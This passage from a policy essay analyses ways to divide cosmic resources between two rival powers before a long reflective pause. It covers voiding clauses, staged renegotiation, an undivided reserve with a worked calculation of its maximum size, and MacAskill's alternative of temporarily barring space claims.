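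A voiding clause would cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, but seldom because of poor judgement alone. Moorhouse would consider broader grounds, with the help of AI judges. The judges would have to ask what the parties could have known when they signed, and ignore how things turned out. That distinction is hard to apply. If B became much stronger than predicted, it could claim that the original forecasts were careless and that it should never have accepted 45%.

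Negotiating in stages would let the parties postpone the decisions they understand least. The first agreement might cover only resources that could be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that period, somewhat like the review the Antarctic Treaty allowed after 30 years. The parties could also tax every share and spend the revenue on needs they discovered later. Forethought suggests nightwatchmen might collect such a tax for scientific research, defence against aliens or shared moral aims.

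| Safeguard | Mistake it could correct | How a stronger party could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on early commitments | Giving up too much | Take most of what the deal left out |
| Voiding clause | Foolish terms | Control the judges, or have its own concessions cancelled |
| Renegotiation in stages | Wrong forecasts, changed values | Demand more at every stage |
| Taxes on every share | Neglect of common needs | Set the rates and direct the spending |
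| Amendable rules | Badly drawn bans | Outlaw its rival's way of life |
| Undivided reserve | Forgotten people and needs | Take the reserve |

Each safeguard needs a later decision or allocation, which a party that has become dominant can try to control. The parties could prevent this by making the terms impossible to change, but that would also make their early mistakes permanent. Requiring everyone's consent to a change only partly solves the problem, because a strong enough state can get consent by making threats.

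An incorruptible judge would solve this problem, but the parties would need to trust it at least as much as the enforcer that guards their boundaries, and its task would be harder. The enforcer only has to establish whether a probe has crossed a boundary, while the judge would have to decide whether an old bargain was wise or whether a new kind of mind deserves a share. Honest judges could disagree about either question, so a corrupt ruling would be hard to recognise.

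### How large could a reserve be?

If the parties can't entirely prevent later shifts in power from affecting who gets what, they could limit how much is at stake by permanently dividing most cosmic resources and leaving only a reserve for later decisions.

This example, calculated here from the earlier figures, shows how large the reserve could be. A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 today to 0.3 at the end of the pause, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting at either date. The parties leave a fraction R of the resources undivided and split the rest 60:40 in A's favour. In this example, the divided part is secure, so after the pause they can fight only over the reserve.

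B could then get 0.7R − 0.1 by fighting, so it would let A have up to 0.3R + 0.1 of the total from the reserve to keep the peace. A could get 0.5 by fighting for everything today. A therefore waits if

0.6(1 − R) + 0.3R + 0.1 ≥ 0.5,

which means that R can be at most two thirds. If the reserve is no larger than that, A has no reason to fight early, even though its power will halve.

Two thirds is the limit only if B is as generous as it can be without preferring war. If B leaves A no more than A could get by fighting for the reserve, the limit falls to one sixth. If a war over a smaller prize would do proportionately less damage, the limit is half even with B at its most generous. The earlier example of releasing space in stages used that assumption about damage and gave A a smaller title, 55% instead of 60%, so only a third could stay undivided.

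If A were more cautious, it would accept a much larger reserve. With the stakes and logarithmic utility of Moorhouse's model, fighting today is worth about 251 of the 10,000 units to A. So A would prefer 60% of the divided part to a war, even if 95% of all resources went into the reserve and A expected to get nothing from it.

All of these limits depend on the divided part being secure. If B could overturn the whole division after the pause, A could hope for at most 0.4 of the total, and would fight today however small the reserve was. Suppose instead that A is unsure whether the division will hold, and expects 0.4 if it doesn't. Even with a generous B, A needs more confidence that the division will hold as the reserve grows. To choose not to fight, it must be 50% confident with a reserve of a third, 67% with a reserve of half, and certain with a reserve of two thirds.

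In this example, the two powers also end up with the entire reserve, and future people and digital minds get nothing. To keep the reserve for others, the parties would have to guard it as closely as their own shares. A would then compare 0.6(1 − R) with the 0.5 it could win today, so it would agree to reserve at most a sixth of the resources. That is a great many galaxies, but far less than the 99.9% that equal shares for ten trillion digital minds would require.

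### Barring claims instead

MacAskill proposes almost the opposite policy in *How to Make the Future Better*. He would rather keep a decision open when nobody yet has the wisdom to make it. He suggests restricting the ownership or use of space resources for now, or requiring many countries to approve any claim. The restrictions could start automatically, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws and treaties could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes.

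This would be much easier to start than an advance division, because governments would not have to agree on anybody's share. MacAskill thinks they might accept such a clause without much resistance, since few expect rapid settlement soon. It would also fit existing law. According to Common Wealth, until recently people read the Outer Space Treaty as ruling out private as well as national appropriation, since private property normally depends on a state to guarantee it.

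MacAskill would make major new commitments explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A division that lasted through a pause of 10,000 years would last more than 500 times as long. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

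A ban on claims answers most of the objections to early division. Nobody signs away a galaxy before understanding its value, no autocracy gains a permanent domain, and people born during the pause can take part in the eventual decision. But for A, a ban is the same as putting everything into the reserve. A can expect 0.5 from a war today and at most 0.4 after the pause, so a simple ban gives it no reason to wait.

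Either of two changes to the example would make the ban sufficient. A would wait if it expected its chance of winning to stay at or above 0.4, since a generous B could then leave it with half. A would also wait if it expected the reflection to make every galaxy at least a quarter more valuable to it, because 0.4 of the improved total would then be worth at least as much as 0.5 of the present one. States therefore need to divide resources before reflecting only if they neither trust the balance of power nor expect the reflection to make those resources much more valuable to them.

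Making the ban temporary would not reassure A, because each renewal would be a new negotiation that A entered weaker than before. A short interim agreement could still be useful if the parties spent it preparing a permanent division. Intelsat took nine years to move from interim to permanent terms. That would be a tiny part of a long pause, but it could be too long during very fast growth. At the American and Chinese growth rates in Astral Codex Ten's example, if two economies started equal, one would be more than seven times as large as the other by the time the permanent terms took effect.

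MacAskill himself thinks the world will probably not choose to delay. He thinks whoever grabs resources first may keep them, and he wants people to work on fairer ways to allocate them in case the delay fails. He also argues that commitments about how space resources are *used* should be temporary, so that the parties could review them every 20 years even if they had already settled who owned what.
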